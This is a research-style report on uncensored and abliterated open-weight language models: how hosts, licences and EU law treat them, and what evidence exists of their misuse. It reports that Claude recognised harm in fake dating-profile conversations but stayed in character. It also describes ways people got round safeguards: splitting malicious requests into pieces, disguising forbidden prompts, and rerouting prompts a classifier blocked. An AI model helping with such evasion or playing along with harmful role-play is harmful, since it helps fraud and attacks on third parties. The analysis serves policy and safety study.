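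Some companies now pay for new uncensored models as well as using free ones. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models for text, images, video and sound, commissioned an uncensored text model from Hartford. His early releases helped start the public trade in such models. Other people have published 73 repackaged versions of the Venice.ai model, which Venice.ai reports refuses 2.2% of requests.

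The company sells another uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens, a price that will discourage almost nobody.

Abliteration.ai, the service aimed at security testers, offers its stripped models through a web browser or a programming interface, according to SC Media. A hosted service like this lets people use large models they could not run at home, which can increase both the number of people with access and their chance of success.

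A hosted service also makes external safeguards possible again. The company could block requests about mass-casualty weapons while allowing security testing and adult fiction. Abliteration.ai has left such limits mostly to its customers, though SC Media reports that the company is working on preventing violence.

Services can also find it hard to enforce their limits. The role-play company with 14,000 users forbids prompts involving child sexual abuse and has begun removing them, but Lin and colleagues found that some users disguised theirs to evade the rule. A filter for forbidden words will miss such prompts, so the company would need to judge what the conversation is about.

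### What hosting sites do

Hugging Face has a content policy, but Lin and colleagues found that the site relied on user reports instead of searching for uncensored models itself. It had labelled 16.5% of the models in their census as not suitable for all audiences, which warns visitors but leaves the models available.

In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while thousands of other uncensored models remained. Nvidia's purchase of the site has made enforcement of the policy a bigger issue, because a much larger company is now responsible for it.

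The International AI Safety Report, as WXXI News describes it, suggests that hosts could restrict models trained specifically for "harmful purposes". Such a rule would spare researchers and novelists who have good reasons to want a model without refusals, but a maker could easily evade it by deleting the word "cyberattack" from a model's description and publishing the same weights. A rule against all models without refusals would be harder to evade, but it would also cover many base models that were never trained to refuse.

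Hosts could look for uncensored models more actively. Lin and colleagues considered it impractical to test all of the roughly 700,000 language models they believed were on Hugging Face in June 2024, since installing each one takes at least ten minutes. Installing them all would take more than 13 years on one machine, but a large company with 1,000 suitable machines could do it in about five days, plus the time for the tests. It could also use a classifier to choose which models to test first. Testing would help with mistakes such as the one Lin and colleagues' classifier made when it took Llama-3.2-1B for uncensored. That model has had safety training, but its description warns of unpredictable output.

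Lin and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and five other hosts. Two of the smaller hosts, OpenCSG (with 2,473 of the models) and WiseModel (with one), promised to use the results to improve their services.

According to WXXI News, the developer of the automated tool is working to keep it available if hosts remove abliterated models. He compares AI to a search engine, objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and argues that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would "lock in power structure forever".

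However, the models whose constraints the public can strip today are weaker than the ones companies keep, so having them does little to balance those companies' power. To address the concern about companies deciding what is acceptable, Sokhansanj suggests that developers let communities or individuals adjust a model's values, so that fewer people would feel they needed a fully uncensored one. This could satisfy a novelist who wants to write a convincing murderer, but not someone who wants help killing a person.

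### What licences forbid

Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not prohibit removing refusals or restrict what people use the result for. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids deliberately removing safety measures. Such terms have not stopped people from modifying Llama models, which account for 4,386 of the 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's census. That count includes all Llama versions, which have different licences.

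Lin and colleagues checked whether the web applications they found were allowed to make money from their models. Of the 98 uncensored models in use, 25 had licences that restricted commercial use, and 25 of the 52 applications were breaking such terms. These terms cover commercial use rather than safety, but breaking them could still give a model's developer grounds to act against a business that sells access to the model. A company with a website and customers is easier to find and sue than an anonymous account, so licences are more likely to restrain paid services than hobbyists.

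### Lawmakers and the law

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models, WXXI News reports, citing Politico. The host was the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center, a research group backed by the Department of Homeland Security. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that such software was readily available on "kind of the black market" and that people could use it to build weapons of mass destruction.

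The models are easier to get than his comment suggests, because they are on public websites. His claim about weapons needs more support. A demonstration can show that a model answers a dangerous question, but an uplift trial is needed to show whether the answer would help someone succeed.

Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at the research group, worries more about the models encouraging users than about the information they provide. He describes some abliterated models cheerfully praising a user's idea of making a bomb. Ordinary assistants are often cheerful too, and removing their refusals may extend that tone to plans they would otherwise have rejected. Such encouragement could put an isolated person at risk even if the instructions were useless.

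The account of the April event describes a demonstration but no new law. In the European Union, the AI Act already covers people who modify general-purpose models, but its threshold excludes nearly everyone who removes a model's constraints. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

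A common estimate of the computing power needed for training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of calculations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. (N and D have different meanings here from those in the earlier formulas.) For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, C is about 7.2 × 10²³, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Training the finished model on another 10 million tokens of harmful answers would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ calculations, or one 500,000th of the threshold. Abliteration involves no ordinary retraining at all.

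The Commission's rule makes sense for most modifications, since it spares a small firm that adapts a model for customer service from the duties of a major developer. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a modification affects refusals. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer most harmful requests.

Other parts of the Act can still apply to a business that offers a stripped model to the public. For example, the business generally has to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, and it must not offer a system for a use the Act bans. People who run a model for purely personal reasons are exempt from the duties of professional users.

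The Act places the heaviest duties on the original developers of the most powerful models, which it presumes to pose systemic risk if their training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers have to assess and reduce serious risks even if they publish the weights. They can test what a stripped version could do, leave dangerous material out of the training data or decide not to release the model, but they have to act before anyone downloads it.

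## Recorded misuse

Thousands of uncensored models are publicly available, but researchers know much less about the harm people have done with them. They have traced dozens of online services to these models but usually have no evidence about victims. The best-documented crimes involve commercial models with safeguards, whose developers can see what their customers do. Developers can't see how people use a model on a private computer, so the shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence that uncensored models do little harm.

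### The models behind malicious services

Criminals were using uncensored models by 2024. The 2024 paper *Malla* examined 212 malicious applications of language models and identified eight models behind them. According to Lin and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on *Malla*, these applications wrote phishing emails, built phishing websites and produced code for attacks. Some ran on uncensored models, while others used jailbreak prompts, which are messages worded to get round an ordinary model's refusals.

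For their 2025 census, Lin and colleagues looked for services that ran on the models they had counted. They found 188 websites that seemed to offer uncensored text and identified the models behind 65 of them. Of those 65 sites, 52 run uncensored models. The researchers identified the models on 30 of the 52 from network traffic, and on the other 22 from settings pages or users' posts in discussion groups.

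Traffic is probably the better evidence, because users can be mistaken and services sometimes disguise their models. The role-play company with 14,000 users had renamed its two uncensored models, apparently to hide their origin, and the researchers identified them only through its users' discussions. Most of the services also offered ordinary models, so knowing that a service has an uncensored one doesn't show which model wrote a particular message.

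The researchers classed 43 of the 52 as malicious, but their definition includes erotic role-play and storytelling, which may involve only consenting adults. They also found 229 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models. The evidence linking an application to a model is strongest there because anyone can read the code. Only 14 of these applications were malicious by their definition, all of them for role-play or storytelling. The paper's summary mentions "hundreds of malicious applications", but its counts reach the hundreds only if they include the many GitHub applications that the researchers considered benign.

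The evidence from criminal forums is weaker. Lin and colleagues searched three forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings, of which 20 advertised applications. An advertisement shows only what the seller claims to use. The seller of WormGPT, for example, claimed that it ran on GPT-J-6B, a base model that was never trained to refuse. Buyers can't easily check such claims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal group that advertised cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model without telling them.

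### What the count of malicious applications measures

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* gives a much higher count. Its census covers 1,643 GitHub applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. 10a Labs classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud or making malware, or for content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It considered the other 1,232 ambiguous, since people could use them for good or bad purposes.

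Lin and colleagues' results for GitHub imply a rate of only 6%. The two teams used different search methods and different definitions of "malicious". Two people reviewed Lin and colleagues' applications, while a language model sorted 10a Labs' applications in a single pass that nobody checked. Many of the applications would be hard for anyone to classify. For example, the collection includes 257 cybersecurity tools, and a security tester and a criminal may want the same tool.

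Even a correct label describes only what someone built an application to do, not whether anyone ran it, whether it worked or whether it harmed anybody. So a student's abandoned experiment counts as much as a tool that a fraudster uses every day.

The best available sign of interest is GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. One developer's two attack tools, both built on the same uncensored model, have 201 and 25 stars. Stars may understate use, because 110 of the applications mention a connection to the messaging service Telegram, where people could use them without visiting GitHub. The count also leaves out private tools, and serious criminals have good reason not to publish theirs.

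### Cases that mention an uncensored model

Some published cases go further than a stated purpose, but most identify the model poorly.

| Case | Evidence about the model | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts describing child sexual abuse on a role-play service | Users' discussions identify two uncensored models, but the service offers others too | Moderate for the service, weak for any one conversation |
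| One developer's two attack tools on GitHub | The published projects identify an uncensored model | Strong, but with no evidence of an attack |
| WormGPT | The seller's claim | Weak, and the model was never stripped |
| A claim in a pro-ISIS chat room | The writer mentions an "uncensored" AI without naming it | Very weak |
| A request for help with scam calls on a crime forum | Another user recommends the automated abliteration tool | Very weak, since nothing shows that the first user tried it |
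| An arrest in Albuquerque over sexual images of children | Investigators name an app but no underlying model | None |

The chat-room and scam-call cases come from WXXI News, which got them from organizations that monitor extremists and criminals. In the chat-room case, someone claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. That person may have been boasting, and someone who gets an answer from a model is still far from having a bomb.

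The Albuquerque case involves an arrest, but there is even less evidence about the model. New Mexico Political Report's *Albuquerque man arrested for using AI to create child porn* (2026) says investigators accuse a man of using readily available apps to turn innocent photographs of children into sexual images. They found him through a tip from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and an internet address. The apps may have used an image model stripped of its safeguards, one that never had any, or one whose safeguards failed.

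None of the six is a proven crime in which investigators identified a constraint-stripped model. Other cases may well have gone unrecorded, because prosecutors have to prove what the defendant did and usually have little reason to establish whether the software had ever refused requests.

### Offenders who used guarded models

Anthropic gives far more detail about offenders who used its ordinary models. Its September 2026 report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and selected because they were notable, not typical. Except for one case of copying a model's abilities, these operations involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos models.

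- Hackers suspected of links to the ShinyHunters group stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records.
- A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.
- A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, got into the systems of at least 14 organizations, mostly connected with European politics.
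- An app company in China ran more than 4,700 fake dating profiles on Claude, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

These offenders did not need a stripped model. Some hid their purpose or divided the work into pieces that looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian developer, who got further by asking for parts of the spying software in separate, smaller sessions. The instructions behind the dating profiles read like ordinary role-play. In a few of those conversations, while reasoning, Claude recognized the harm but stayed in character.

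In the added-harm formula, p0 was already high for these offenders. It may have been higher than p1, since most public uncensored models are small, while the hackers were using Claude to run long attacks with many agents. A stripped version of a much stronger open model could raise p1.

Refusals and classifiers led some people to use other models. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developers then sent biology prompts to more permissive models and wrote a test to check that prompts Claude would normally reject did not reach it.

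Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and nothing in its account suggests that the other models had lost their constraints. But the case is good evidence that when one model refuses a request, people look for another. If all the commercial models blocked such requests, a stripped open-weight model would be an obvious next choice.

xAI has also found offenders among its users. It claims that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports, which led to at least 244 arrests, according to Geo News' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, though several reports may concern one person and some investigations may still be open. The figures come from xAI's lawsuit against a user, in which it had an interest in showing that it enforces its rules.

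OpenAI reported a ChatGPT user to the FBI over a message about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August to charges including written threats to kill (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*).

### Who leaves a record

Much of the difference between the two sets of cases comes from monitoring. In the Florida case, Anthropic's staff told police about a conversation in which a user allegedly wrote that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and police arrested her. If she had sent the same message to a model running on her own laptop, no company would have read it.

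The privacy comes from where the model runs, not from removing its refusals. An unmodified open-weight model on a laptop is as private as a stripped one, while a stripped model on a hosted service may leave records on the company's computers. Some of the role-play service's prompts became public through such records; Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 news report based on hacked data.

A simple expression shows how strongly monitoring can affect the evidence:

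recorded cases = actual cases × d,

where d is the chance that someone detects a case and identifies the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people commit crimes with guarded models and another 1,000 with stripped ones. If d is 20% for the guarded models and 0.5% for the stripped ones, the records will contain about 200 cases of the first kind and five of the second. A reader of those records would think that guarded models were involved in 40 times as much crime, although the true numbers were equal.

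Finding no confirmed cases at all would also say little. If there were n independent crimes with stripped models, the chance that none of them produced a record would be

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If d, the chance that a crime leaves a record, were 0.5%, there would be a 37% chance that 200 crimes left no record at all. An empty record would therefore be good evidence against thousands of such crimes, but not against dozens or even a few hundred. It would be weaker evidence if d were lower. Nobody has measured d, and it probably varies with the crime. A bombing would lead police to search the attacker's computer, but the victim of a phishing email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it.

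Monitoring also misses a lot of misuse on guarded services. The French-speaking activist worked for a month on stolen access keys, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners. Some users of the virologists' platform reached Claude through a service that kept no copy of their conversations. Even when a record exists, it helps only if the company acts on it. Tom's Hardware reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI for not warning police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose account the company had allegedly identified eight months earlier.

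A company can also lose the ability to monitor a project that begins on its service. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The ban ended Claude's help with the software but did not affect the platform, which runs on local models. In another case, a Chinese military researcher connected targeting software to a model on an internal network while also using Claude. Neither account indicates that anyone removed the local model's constraints, and spying on phone records may not require a model without refusals.

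Police could fill part of this gap when they seize a computer. A model's files usually remain on the disk, and investigators could compare them with published models to see whether someone had removed the refusals. They would also need the conversations or other evidence of use, because many people download models that they never use for a crime.

To estimate how much harm the stripped model added, researchers could give the offender's requests to the guarded models available at the time, with some attempts at rewording. If those models gave equally useful answers, the offender probably didn't need the stripped one, though using a guarded model might have left a record.
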